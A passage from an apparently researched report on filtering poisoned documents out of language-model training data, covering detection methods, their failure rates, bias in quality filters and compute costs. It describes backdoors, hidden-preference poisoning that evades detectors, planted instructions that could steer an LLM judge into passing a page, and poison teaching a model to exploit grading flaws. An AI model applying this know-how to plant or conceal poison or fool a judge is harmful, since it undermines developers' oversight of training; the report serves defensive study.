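*TraceGuard*, also from September 2026, reports much better results from comparing examples with one another. It filters collections of images paired with text, such as captions. Suppose an attacker puts the same brand name in the captions of photos of a beach, a kitchen and a truck. Each caption may be plausible on its own, since a brand can appear anywhere, but the captions are more alike than the photos.

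The method uses public models to turn every image and text into a list of numbers, and finds each example's ten nearest neighbours by image and by text. It then computes six features:

- how similar the texts are among examples with similar images
- how similar the images are among examples with similar texts
- how much the result changes if one looks for image neighbours first and text neighbours second, or the reverse
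- how much similarity is lost in moving from one kind of neighbour to the other
- how common the example's most frequent short phrase is in the collection
- how much closer the text gets to those of similar images if one phrase is deleted.

A clean example can have an extreme value on any one of these features, so *TraceGuard* combines them into five rankings and counts how often each example ranks in the top 10 percent. It uses these counts to choose initial suspects, then checks whether they share a phrase that is uncommon elsewhere. If they do, it can add other examples with that phrase and drop suspects without it. Users do not need to know the attack or how much of the data is poisoned.

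Across 19 attack set-ups, the method removed an average of 98.4 percent of the poison and 5.4 percent of the clean examples. The alternative with the highest recall, which uses image-and-language models to check whether each text fits its image, caught an average of 46.9 percent of the poison and wrongly flagged 23.0 percent of the clean examples. This supports the idea that poisoned documents can be easier to find as a group than one at a time.

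At a false positive rate of 5.4 percent, a developer would discard about 540 million clean documents from a corpus of 10 billion. FineWeb's developers accepted larger losses for better benchmark scores, so a developer might accept this one if the filter really removed 98.4 percent of the poisoned documents. The filter would not be useful for identifying poisoned documents, because if the corpus contained 250 of them, only about one in 2.2 million flagged documents would be poisoned.

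There are several reasons to doubt that the recall would be nearly as high on web text. Five of the six features need images, and only the phrase count would work on text alone. The largest collection had about 592,000 examples, roughly 17,000 times fewer than a corpus of 10 billion documents. The paper's own stress tests also show that the results are fragile:

- When the team varied the share of poison for one attack, the filter found none of it at any of the four rates tested below 5 percent, while still removing 10 percent of the data. Yet in the main test, where the figures imply that only about 0.3 percent of the data was poisoned, it found all the poison from the same attack.
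- For that attack, replacing the model that processes the images and text with a related one reduced recall from 100 to 1 percent.
- Recall for another attack fell from 100 to 12.7 percent when the attacker knew how the filter worked, and the attack remained effective.

High recall also did not always stop an attack. In one case the filter removed 91 percent of the poison, but the attack still succeeded 94 percent of the time, about as often as before. The remaining 9 percent was evidently enough to teach the behaviour, since removing all the poison in a follow-up test reduced the success rate to 1.6 percent.

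### Text addressed to AI systems

Some web text is written for AI systems to read. A page might contain an instruction for any AI reader to recommend a product, or an invented conversation in which an assistant gives the answer the page's author wants. Such text is a narrower target than poison in general, and a developer could build a cascade to detect it, with a word list to select candidate documents and a language model judge to check them.

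The filter by Tice and colleagues removed 9.3 percent of the data. A broad word list that flagged the same share of a 10-billion-document corpus would produce about 930 million candidates, assuming documents and tokens are affected equally. Most would be news, fiction, technical writing and other ordinary discussion of AI. The judge would have to recognise the pages that address a model directly, some of which are tutorials on writing prompts or security research that quotes attacks. If a developer only wants to keep instructions addressed to models out of training, it may not matter much who wrote them or why, and the developer could delete quotations as well.

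Such a filter would miss most of the poison in the pretraining experiments. A model in pretraining learns to predict text rather than follow instructions in it, so a poisoned document only has to show the trigger and the behaviour together and need not address the model. The filter might catch the agent poison that imitated chat transcripts, but that poison was less effective than the version in technical prose.

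Instructions addressed to AI systems are a more immediate problem for the judge. A language model receives the developer's prompt and the document as one sequence of tokens, so it may follow an instruction in the document instead of only assessing it. A page containing an instruction to classify it as safe could pass for that reason alone. A judge with 99 percent recall on ordinary test documents might have close to zero recall on such pages. Anthropic's synthetic test documents could not reveal this weakness, because they were answers to science and weapons questions and contained no instructions to the judge.

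A small classifier such as ModernBERT is less exposed to instructions in a document because it only outputs a score and was never trained to follow instructions, though unusual wording can still mislead it. A developer could use one to remove documents containing text addressed to an AI reader before they reach the judge, or could flag any document that contains an attempt to influence the verdict. To measure the risk, they could add such instructions to documents that the judge already flags and count how many verdicts change.

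The danger is smaller if the judge only labels training data for a classifier. In *Deep Ignorance*, about 35 million pretraining documents contained enough listed terms to become candidates, and Llama labelled about 75,000 of them. If the candidates had included 250 poisoned documents and the sample was random, Llama would have read fewer than one of the 250 on average, and a single wrong label among 198,000 training documents would hardly have affected the classifier. A judge that makes the final decision on every candidate would read all 250.

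## Poison whose individual documents look ordinary

Perplexity filters, classifiers and language model judges examine one document at a time, so they cannot detect poisoned documents that contain nothing objectionable on their own.

A page may state a false rule in normal prose, like the poison that Hu and colleagues call declaration-based, and only a reader who knows the facts will notice. Other poison consists entirely of harmless texts, and the model changes because thousands of them share a slight tendency. A model can also learn a behaviour from text in which that behaviour never appears, so even a search for the exact words of the planted response finds nothing.

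### What one document can reveal

Suppose a page lists three things people forget when planning a party: ice, bin liners and extension cords. An American would probably have written "trash bags", so the list is slight evidence that the author is British, or perhaps only likes Britain. Nobody would delete the page for that, but thousands of pages with similar leanings might influence a model.

There is an exact limit on what a filter can do with such weak evidence. For any filter that judges documents singly, with recall *r* and false positive rate *f*,

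*r* − *f* ≤ TV(*P*, *Q*).

*P* and *Q* are the probability distributions of poisoned and clean documents. TV is the total variation distance between them, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of documents. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. A better judge can get closer to the limit set by TV but cannot exceed it.

Suppose that, on the best possible test, the scores of clean and poisoned documents are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that poisoned documents score 0.05 higher on average. The total variation distance between the two distributions is then about 0.02, so the share of poisoned documents that any filter flags can exceed the share of clean ones by at most about 2 percentage points. A filter that used this test and flagged 5 percent of clean documents would catch about 5.5 percent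 of poisoned ones.

Large batches are much easier to judge than single documents. If the scores are independent, the average over 10,000 documents has a standard deviation of 0.01, so a wholly poisoned batch scores five standard deviations higher than a clean one. A threshold halfway between the two would classify 99.4 percent of batches correctly. But the developer has to know which documents belong together. If the same 10,000 documents are scattered through a corpus of 10 billion, they raise the corpus average by only 0.005 of that average's standard deviation.

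### Hidden preferences in harmless answers

The best-known example of a trace spread over many texts is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their set-up, in which a "teacher" model is instructed to be obsessed with cats, for example, and then continues sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained only on those numbers sometimes shows a preference for cats too, although there is no mention of cats in the numbers.

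Subliminal learning has mostly required a teacher and student from the same model family. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. If that is right, the effect might not occur in pretraining, which adjusts all of a model's parameters.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, produced a similar effect that does work across model families. They gave a model a hidden preference for Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. They then had it write short answers to ordinary requests from Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 instructions with answers, and discarded the answers in which the preference was visible.

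The team then fine-tuned four models on the answers, including ordinary copies of the two models that had written them, and asked each model roughly 50 versions of a question about its favourite thing in some category. Models trained on clean answers almost never named the target, while most of those trained on poisoned answers named it often. The preference even passed from Gemma 3, an open model from Google, to OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

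To check that their detectors worked, Draganov and colleagues first tried them on a standard backdoor dataset with a conspicuous trigger word. One detector, which compared word frequencies with those in a reference dataset, caught every poisoned example and flagged no clean ones. A language model judge also caught every poisoned example but flagged 6 percent of the clean ones.

None of these detectors flagged more than 6 percent of the new poison examples. The table gives recall for answers written by Gemma 3.

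| Detector | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency, ordinary reference | 4.1% | 4.3% | 4.2% | 5.1% |
| Word frequency, clean version as reference | 4.4% | 4.4% | 4.3% | 5.4% |
| Judge, not told of the attack | 0.3% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Judge told how the attack worked | 1.4% | 2.3% | 2.8% | 5.8% |

The team set the ordinary word-frequency check to a false positive rate of 5 percent. At that rate, its recall is no better than chance. The uninformed judge flagged 7.8 percent of a clean dataset, a larger share than in any poisoned dataset. The informed judge was given the target, the method, the name of the model that wrote the answers, and examples. It mostly flagged answers loosely connected to the target, including a party list that contained bin liners.

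Recall in this test is low partly because the team had already discarded the answers in which the preference was visible. More importantly, the remaining answers still changed the models.

Knowing the attack helps much more when each example contains a definite sign of it. Draganov and colleagues also rebuilt two attacks that hide a code in ordinary-looking answers to multiple-choice questions. A judge given the codebook and a description of the attack caught all the encoded examples and flagged none of the clean ones.

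### What happened after filtering

The next table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after the team applied each defence to its training data. As a baseline, they removed 10 percent of the examples at random. They also had a language model paraphrase every answer.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% | 60% |
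| Word frequency, clean version as reference | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% | 61% |
| Judge told how the attack worked | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% | 50% |
| Paraphrasing | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% | 33% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% | 50% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% | 63% |
| SPECTRE | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% | 58% |
| Isolation forest | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% | 57% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% | 32% |

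With about 50 questions per test, each figure has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points, so many of the differences may be noise. Paraphrasing probably helped, since the average over the four targets fell from 60 to 33 percent in GPT-4.1 Mini and from 57 to 39 percent in GPT-4.1. Draganov and colleagues call these reductions marginal, which seems too pessimistic, but paraphrasing clearly did not stop the attack. This suggests that some of the preference is conveyed by what the answers say or how they frame it, not just by their exact wording. The team has not identified the features responsible.

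Activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and isolation forest look for unusual examples or groups in a model's representations of the data. They also failed, but this is only weak evidence that they would fail on a web corpus, because they generally rely on most of the data being clean, and here every example was poisoned.

The last row is more informative. The team trained a small language model on labelled examples of clean answers and of the poison for all four targets, which a real developer would not have. The model picked the right class out of five about 30 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Even with this training, it could tell little about where a single short answer came from. Deleting every answer it did not label clean stopped the Stalin attack but not the other three.

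Draganov and colleagues also made a version with a trigger, in which the model expresses a preference for Catholicism when Reagan is mentioned. Half of its 50,000 examples were clean. The backdoor survived both the informed judge and paraphrasing. They did not test whether a person reading the data would notice a pattern that the automated methods missed.

Questioning the finished model was more successful, at least for the attack without a trigger. When the team asked models directly about their preferences, a judge thought something was wrong in every evaluation of that attack, compared with 30 percent of evaluations of a clean model. The same questions were much less effective on the models with a trigger.

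### Why 250 such documents may not be enough

These experiments fine-tuned models, usually on entirely poisoned data. When the team added clean data, the effect depended on the percentage of examples that were poisoned. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000.

That differs greatly from the result of Souly and colleagues, whose backdoor needed a nearly constant number of documents. A comment on the follow-up post *phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning* offers a plausible explanation. Without a trigger, the planted preference applies everywhere, so every clean example counteracts it. Clean text rarely does this to a backdoor.

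In both datasets, 40 percent of the examples were poisoned. If 250 of 10 billion documents are poisoned, the share is 16 million times smaller. *Phantom Transfer* therefore provides no evidence that 250 such documents would affect a pretrained model. It is more relevant to developers who fine-tune on another model's answers, or who include a large amount of text from one outside source.

Dilution doesn't always protect the model, though. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found poison that had little effect until they added clean data. In one experiment, the poisoned examples all came with a particular prompt and showed a model exploiting flaws in how its work was graded. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned responses 7 percent of the time, about as often as before training. When 80 percent of the training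 data was clean, the rate rose to 16 percent with that prompt but didn't change with an ordinary one.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In a stripped-down version, the strength of the trait is

*a* × task + *b* × trigger,

where each variable is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. In the poisoned data the task and the trigger always occur together, so training determines only the sum, *a* + *b* = 1. Regularisation, a preference for simpler solutions, favours attributing the trait to the task, and the trait then does not appear in other situations. Clean examples of the same task have neither the trigger nor the trait, so they force *a* to 0. That leaves *b* = 1, which is a backdoor.

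One way to check a suspicious dataset is to fine-tune a small model on it and look for changes in behaviour. In these experiments, that test would have missed the poison. However, the experiments used small models and specially constructed datasets, and nobody has shown the effect in pretraining. The effect also requires clean data that resembles the poison but lacks the trigger, and an attacker may not find such data in a web corpus.

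### Behaviour that never appears in the corpus

A developer who suspects a particular harmful output could search the corpus for it. *Winter Soldier* describes pretraining experiments in which such a search would find nothing. The experiments aim to protect data by letting a dataset's owner test whether someone trained a model on it. The owner plants text in the dataset, then later gives the model a secret prompt and checks for a secret response. Neither the prompt nor the response appears in the training data. Instead, the planted text changes the model's parameters in roughly the same way as training on the secret pair would.

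Bouaziz and three co-authors trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on educational web pages and synthetic text, with less than 0.005 percent of the tokens poisoned. For the largest model, trained on 10 billion tokens, that is fewer than 500,000 poisoned tokens, or about 2,000 passages of 256 tokens each.

Both the prompts and the responses were random tokens, which makes it possible to calculate how often an unpoisoned model would succeed by chance. The vocabulary has 49,136 tokens. The probability that a randomly chosen token is among a model's 20 most likely predictions is therefore

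20 / 49,136 ≈ 0.0004.

The test of the largest model used four secret responses of five tokens each. An unpoisoned model had about a 1 in 10⁵⁵ chance of doing as well, which would require ranking about 17 of the 20 secret tokens among its top 20 predictions. Poisoning did not significantly change scores on standard benchmarks. Larger models learned the secrets more readily.

A model may learn a behaviour that is absent from its training corpus. However, the planted passages were gibberish, and a quality classifier from NVIDIA rated them all low quality. The team also repeated a limited set of passages to reach the required amount, so removing duplicates would delete many of them.

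The attack also assumes that the attacker knows the target model's architecture and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). The secret responses were meaningless, so it is unclear whether the attack would work as well for a complex harmful behaviour. No published pretraining experiment seems to have used a small number of fluent documents to plant a behaviour absent from the training data.

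### Comparing whole datasets

If the evidence is spread over many documents, a detector can try to combine it. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) tested a method called GradDiff on the poisoned and clean datasets from *Phantom Transfer*. GradDiff found the planted preferences without prior information about what to look for.

GradDiff uses gradients, which describe how each of a model's parameters would have to change to make a given text more probable. One document's gradient mostly reflects its subject and wording. If a developer subtracts the gradients of clean documents from those of similar poisoned ones and averages over many pairs, the differences specific to each pair tend to cancel out, while any shared tendency remains. With 4,000 pairs, the random variation in the average is about 63 times smaller than in a single pair, so a shift of 0.05 standard deviations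 per pair equals about 3.2 standard deviations of the average.

Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that the experiment used 4,000 poisoned answers, each with a clean counterpart, and that Gemma 3 12B was both teacher and student. It also reports that GradDiff associated the four datasets with British spelling, devotional language, US politics and Soviet history. These labels would show a developer what to investigate, although they are not the exact targets.

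In Barlark, Rosser and colleagues also used their knowledge of the planted preference to choose 1 percent of the poisoned answers and replace them with their clean counterparts. This reduced how often the model named the target from 63 to 31 percent. Replacing 1 percent at random reduced it only to 61 percent, and replacing answers chosen by a language model judge reduced it only to 54 percent. The poison's influence may therefore be less evenly spread than it appears, even if a judge reading the answers cannot tell which ones matter most.

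The main obstacle to using GradDiff on a web corpus is that it needs clean counterparts. Nobody has a second version of a blog post that is identical except for the attacker's influence. A developer could use an older crawl as the reference, but the largest differences would probably come from new products, recent elections and changes in website design.

Even a perfect reference would not solve the problem of rarity. If 250 of 10 billion documents are poisoned, they shift the average gradient by one 40-millionth of the difference between a poisoned document's gradient and a clean one's. To shift the average by three standard errors, each poisoned document would have to differ from clean ones by about 1,200 standard deviations in the relevant direction. A developer could calculate the gradients with a small model, but more computing would not make the poison less rare. Barlark reports that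 Rosser and colleagues call their own test unrealistically favourable, and that their preliminary results in more realistic settings were negative.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a comparison that needs several datasets from one teacher instead of clean counterparts. A developer fine-tunes the same base model separately on each dataset, which produces parameter changes Δ₁ to Δₘ. For any direction *v* in the space of parameters, the coefficient

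*c*ⱼ(*v*) = ⟨Δⱼ, *v*⟩

measures how far dataset *j* moves the model in that direction. Ordinary skills should give coefficients that vary a lot from one dataset to another, because a set of mathematics problems and a set of recipes teach different things. A trait that affects everything the teacher writes should give similar coefficients each time.

This could help a developer who buys several datasets from one supplier. It could also pick up harmless features that the datasets share, such as a formatting style, so someone would still have to interpret the result. On the open web, the developer would first have to know which pages came from the same source, and an attacker can publish on many unrelated sites.

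Small batches are also harder to judge. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) compares a student model whose teacher has a trait with a matched student whose teacher lacks it. The difference between the students is an estimate of how much of the trait the data transmitted. This difference can grow with the number of independently generated examples, so a batch of a few hundred documents may transmit too little for this kind of test to measure.

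A trait may also persist after filtering for reasons other than a hidden trace in the filtered data. Rosser and colleagues cite work by Arthur Conmy in which traits such as negative emotion passed from one model to another even after documents that obviously displayed them were removed. *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail*, by a team at Google DeepMind, considers the possibility that the model acquired the trait in pretraining, in which case it would appear whatever fine-tuning data the developer used. To tell these explanations apart, a developer could fine-tune the same model on answers from an unrelated teacher and see whether the trait still appears.

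## Legitimate text that filters remove

A developer can lower a detector's threshold to catch more poisoned documents, but the detector will also flag more clean ones. Detectors make more mistakes on some kinds of writing than on others, so the harm depends on which clean documents the developer loses.

### Clean text that resembles poison

| Clean text | Why a detector may flag it |
|---|---|
| Code and log output | Identifiers and error dumps look like gibberish, and installation guides tell the reader to download and run programs |
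| Scanned text with errors | Misread letters and missing words raise perplexity |
| Small languages and mixed-language writing | Language models predict them poorly, and a change of language looks like a language-switching backdoor |
| Poetry and song lyrics | The word order is unusual, and repeated lines look like a planted phrase |
| Chat transcripts | Some poison imitates them |
| Security research | It may quote a real trigger together with the behaviour |

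Scanned text is surprisingly common. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) found that Google's patent site supplied more text than any other website to C4, the web corpus on which Google trained its T5 model. Many older patents are scans, which software converts to text imperfectly, and some foreign ones were then machine-translated.

Ordinary filters already give low scores to several of these kinds of text. *propella-1* (2026) reports that perplexity filters penalise code, conversation and technical writing, and *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026) found that quality filters tend to favour structured, factual text over real social media discussion. A poison filter with similar weaknesses would remove more of this text, which is already scarce.

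A search for an attack's trigger would find harmless security research pages that only describe the attack, as well as ones that reproduce a poisoned document in full. Deleting the full reproductions isn't clearly a mistake, because they train the model in the same way as the original.

### What C4's word list removed

C4's blocklist filter deleted every page that contained any word from a list of obscene and offensive terms. The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus without this filter and compared the two versions.

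The list removed 7.6 percent of documents (30 million of 395 million) but 21 percent of tokens (42 billion of 198 billion). The deleted documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430. Any rule that deletes a whole document for one match, including the windowed perplexity filter described earlier, is more likely to delete long documents. If a detector wrongly flags one in 10,000 clean 50-token windows, and its errors are independent, it flags 0.14 percent of clean 700-token pages but 13 percent of clean 70,000-token books.

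The team sorted a random sample of 100,000 deleted pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31 percent of the pages, were mainly sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. Mentions of sexual orientation were more closely associated with deletion than mentions of race or ethnicity. In a sample of 50 deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", 22 percent of those with "lesbian" and 36 percent of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

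The team also estimated the dialect of each page with a model trained on 60 million tweets and census data. The list removed 42 percent of the pages classified as African American English and 32 percent of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 percent for White-aligned English.

These figures depend on a dialect classifier that works poorly on web pages. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American English to check pages that the same classifier had assigned to the dialect. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45 percent of the pages where the classifier's confidence was between 50 and 60 percent, but in only 23 percent of those where it was above 90 percent. Many of the pages without these features were lists of search terms and musicians' names, so some of the 42 percent was probably spam. However,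 Deas and colleagues also used a separate tool that recognises grammatical features, and found that the word list made every feature of the dialect rarer.

### Whose writing counts as high quality

A quality classifier can disadvantage groups of writers even without a list of forbidden words. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt OpenAI's GPT-3 filter, a simple classifier trained to tell books, Wikipedia and popular news links from random web pages. They ran it on 910,000 articles from the websites of 1,410 US high school newspapers and matched the schools to census data.

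A regression on 968 of the schools separated the effects of location, wealth, education and school size. Other things being equal, the average quality score was 6.9 percentage points lower in a wholly rural county than in a wholly urban one. The score rose by 1 point when local home values doubled, or when the share of adults with a college degree rose by 17 points. These effects are modest, and the regression explained only 14 percent of the variation between schools. Subject matter had a much larger effect, with opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scoring 35 points higher than pieces about food.

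The same filter gave similar scores to reliable and unreliable news sources across about 17,600 articles. Among Pulitzer Prize-winning books, it scored poetry and drama lower than nonfiction. Raising its threshold would therefore remove more rural school newspapers and poems but would do little to remove fluent false claims.

### Audits of newer filters

Deas and colleagues also tested 16 more recent language, toxicity and quality filters on web pages from RedPajama-v2, a large and lightly filtered collection. They compared pages that the dialect classifier assigned to African American English with an equal number assigned to White-aligned English. Thirteen of the filters gave the African American English pages lower scores on average. We can't tell from these averages how many pages a filter would delete at its usual threshold, but African American English was also rarer in more heavily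 filtered corpora. It made up about 0.18 percent of documents in RedPajama-v2, 0.03 percent in FineWeb and 0.0009 percent in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational text.

Filters can also remove text about some groups of people more often than text about others. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven filters to five samples of Common Crawl from August 2024, each of about 103,000 documents. They linked names in the text to a database of 10.8 million people, then counted how many mentions of each group each filter removed. C4's word list, applied sentence by sentence, removed 4.2 percent of mentions of Western women and 2.3 percent of mentions of Western men. Part of this gap reflects the filters' purpose, since pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed.

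Quality filters had the opposite effect. One trained on popular news links removed 45 percent of mentions of Western men and 33 percent of mentions of Western women. It kept 55 percent of all sentences, but 69 percent of those that the harm filters had flagged. Tightening it to make the corpus safer would therefore have raised the share of harmful sentences.

### Are false positives cheap?

One view is that removing legitimate text does almost no harm, because developers have more web text than they use. Ai2, for example, left much of the Dolma 3 pool out of its training mix, so losing 1 percent of the pool would still leave plenty.

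Measurements of general ability support this. The biology filters of O'Brien and colleagues caused no visible loss. The team replaced the deleted documents by repeating a little of the remaining text, much as a developer with surplus text would replace them from the surplus. Stricter filtering can even improve a model in a language with less text than English. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) compared two quality classifiers on Arabic web pages, and the one that kept 137 billion words produced a more accurate model than the one that kept 171 billion.

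Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, argue that the deleted text has value. They made five filtered versions of a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, keeping between 2 and 50 percent of it. They then trained models of various sizes on each version, repeating the text many times. Small models did better when trained on filtered text. Among models with at least 330 million parameters, those trained for long enough on the unfiltered sample predicted held-out text better than those trained on any filtered version.

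This advantage requires an enormous amount of computing. Mohri and colleagues project that the full crawl of 240 trillion tokens would overtake a standard filtered version at around 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times the figure they give for the largest training runs. Their filters are also much harsher than one that deletes 1 percent, so the result is compatible with false positives doing little harm today. The result doesn't justify leaving poison in, because they expect models to tolerate irrelevant junk but to learn false statements that appear often enough.

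The other view is that even a low average error rate can mean heavy losses for small groups. If 0.03 percent of FineWeb's documents are in African American English, a filter with a false positive rate of 1 percent could delete all of them, and they would make up only 3 percent of its mistakes. Some regions also have far less text to spare. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) found that regional coverage in FineWeb and its multilingual companion varies by a factor of more than 100. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), keeping the best 10 or 20 percent of the Arabic text meant repeating it ten or five times, respectively, to train a small model. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports that classifier scores shift for languages absent from the training data, so a single threshold may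 treat languages unequally.

It is harder to show that such losses make models ignorant. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,094 questions about obscure facts from pages that a standard quality filter rejects. Each question concerned a fact on which sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910, and 32 models answered without access to the sources. The strongest models gave neither account, or added a wrong one, on only 2 to 3 percent of questions. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters did so on 41 to 81 percent. Even the best model gave both accounts only 52 percent of the time, and models gave both more often when more pages supported the less common account.

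That is consistent with harm from filtering but doesn't prove it. Pan and colleagues kept only facts they could confirm in independent sources such as Wikipedia, so a model could have learned them elsewhere. Also, nobody outside the companies knows which pages most of the developers deleted.

For *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford deliberately removed medical text from FineWeb-Edu and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest models scored close to chance on two medical exams, but their results in other sciences and the humanities did not noticeably change. A model can therefore lose an entire subject without general tests revealing it. Presumably the same would happen if a poison filter removed that text by accident.

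False positives do little harm when they are spread thinly across a corpus, but a poison filter's mistakes are likely to be concentrated in certain kinds of text. A developer who plans to delete flagged text should therefore measure the share of each language, dialect and document type that would be lost, and how much would remain. An overall false positive rate and general benchmarks would miss the most serious losses.

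### Alternatives to deletion

Developers can also keep some of what a filter flags. The simplest way is to give flagged documents a lower weight, for example by training on a random share *w* of them. If the filter has recall *r*, the number of documents an attacker must plant for 250 to remain is on average

*N* = 250 / (1 − *r*(1 − *w*)).

At 90 percent recall, keeping a tenth of the flagged text lowers this number from 2,500 to about 1,320, and keeping half lowers it to about 450. A weight high enough to protect a small dialect removes most of the filter's benefit. Developers could set different weights for different kinds of text. This is easier when a corpus, like RedPajama-v2, keeps low-scoring pages and includes their scores.

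Some developers exempt whole categories of text from filtering. The toxicity filter for *Apertus* (2025), an open multilingual model, skipped code, mathematics and text already selected for educational value. Similar exemptions from a poison filter would be risky, because the most effective agent backdoor in the experiments by Hu and colleagues came from ordinary technical prose.

Another option is to quarantine flagged documents until a second, more careful check. O'Brien and colleagues did this for the text in their final training stage. Their word list alone would have removed 9.4 percent of the documents, but a classifier cleared enough of those to reduce the loss to 5.0 percent. The second check has to be better than the first at recognising poison, or it will release poisoned documents. There could also be millions of documents that neither check can classify, and these would need review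 by a specialist.

A developer can also train on suspect text but confine its effects. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes methods that direct what a model learns from flagged examples into a designated set of parameters, which the developer can later remove. Those parameters also take up some of the influence of harmful examples that the filter missed. The paper concerns dangerous knowledge, so it is unclear whether the methods would confine a backdoor. Removing the parameters would also remove whatever the model had learned from wrongly flagged pages.

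A filter can also remove a passage and keep the rest of the page. Rathi and Radford compared deleting whole documents with filtering single tokens. One version of token filtering keeps the flagged tokens in the model's input but does not train the model to predict them, and the other replaces them with a placeholder. Token filtering removed as much medical knowledge as document filtering and did less damage to knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject.

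This could work well against a document that ends in gibberish, since a model that never learns to predict the gibberish should not learn to produce it. But labelling errors weaken the method, and even Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11 percent of tokens. The method also works only if the poisoned passage can be separated from the rest of the document, which may not be possible for a page of fluent prose that favours one company over another.

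## What it costs to score every document

To check a whole corpus for poisoned documents, a developer has to run a filter over every document. Depending on the filter, this can cost anywhere from a few thousand dollars to more than the cost of training the model.

### The basic formula

When a language model reads a token, it uses each of its parameters in about one multiplication and one addition. Scoring *D* tokens with a model of *P* parameters therefore takes about

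*C* = 2*PD*

operations. For a scorer with 8 billion parameters and a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the original size of FineWeb, that is

2 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 2.4 × 10²³.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip (GPU), can perform roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second on this kind of work, about 40 percent of its theoretical maximum in 16-bit arithmetic. The job would take 6 × 10⁸ seconds on one GPU, or about 167,000 GPU-hours, which is about a week on a cluster of 1,000 GPUs.

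An H100 rented for $2.95 an hour in late November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which makes the total about $490,000. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave a transaction price of $2.74 and a median advertised price of $3.53 in mid-October, which put the total between $460,000 and $590,000. In late 2023 the price was $6.62, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, and the same job would have cost $1.1 million. The SemiAnalysis document also lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026, so a project without a long contract may struggle to rent enough of them.

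The assumed speed is realistic but slightly optimistic. The 4-billion-parameter annotator in *propella-1* processed about 54,000 tokens per second on one H100, including output tokens, which implies 4.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. But each document came with about 800 tokens of instructions. If the software cached the processed instructions and reused them across documents, the true speed was only about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At that speed, the 8-billion-parameter scorer would cost about $760,000.

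### Compared with training

Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token. Two of these are for reading the text, as in scoring, and the other four are for working out how to adjust the parameters. If a developer scores *D*ₛ tokens with a model of *P*ₛ parameters and trains a model of *P*ₜ parameters on *D*ₜ tokens, scoring costs

2*P*ₛ*D*ₛ / (6*P*ₜ*D*ₜ) = (*P*ₛ / 3*P*ₜ) × (*D*ₛ / *D*ₜ)

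of the training run. With an 8-billion-parameter scorer, a 400-billion-parameter model and one pass over the same corpus, this is 8/1,200, or about 0.7 percent. The training run would take 25 million GPU-hours, worth about $74 million at the same rental price.

The share is higher for mixture-of-experts models, because they use only some of their parameters for each token and the formula counts only those. If the 400-billion-parameter model used 20 billion per token, training would take one-twentieth of the compute, and scoring would rise to 13 percent of the training compute. The scorer could also be a mixture-of-experts model, which would lower the share again.

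Repeating data lowers the share. A developer who trains on the corpus four times still scores it only once, so the share falls to a quarter of what it would be for a single pass. But many developers score more text than they train on, which raises the share. The Dolma 3 pool, for example, has 57 percent more tokens than the training mix.

| Model trained | Cost of an 8-billion-parameter scorer, as a share of training |
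|---|---|
| 400 billion parameters, all active | 0.7% |
| 400 billion parameters, 20 billion active | 13% |
| 32 billion parameters, trained on the Dolma 3 mix after scoring the whole pool | 13% |
| 8 billion parameters | 33% |
| 1.6 billion parameters | 167% |

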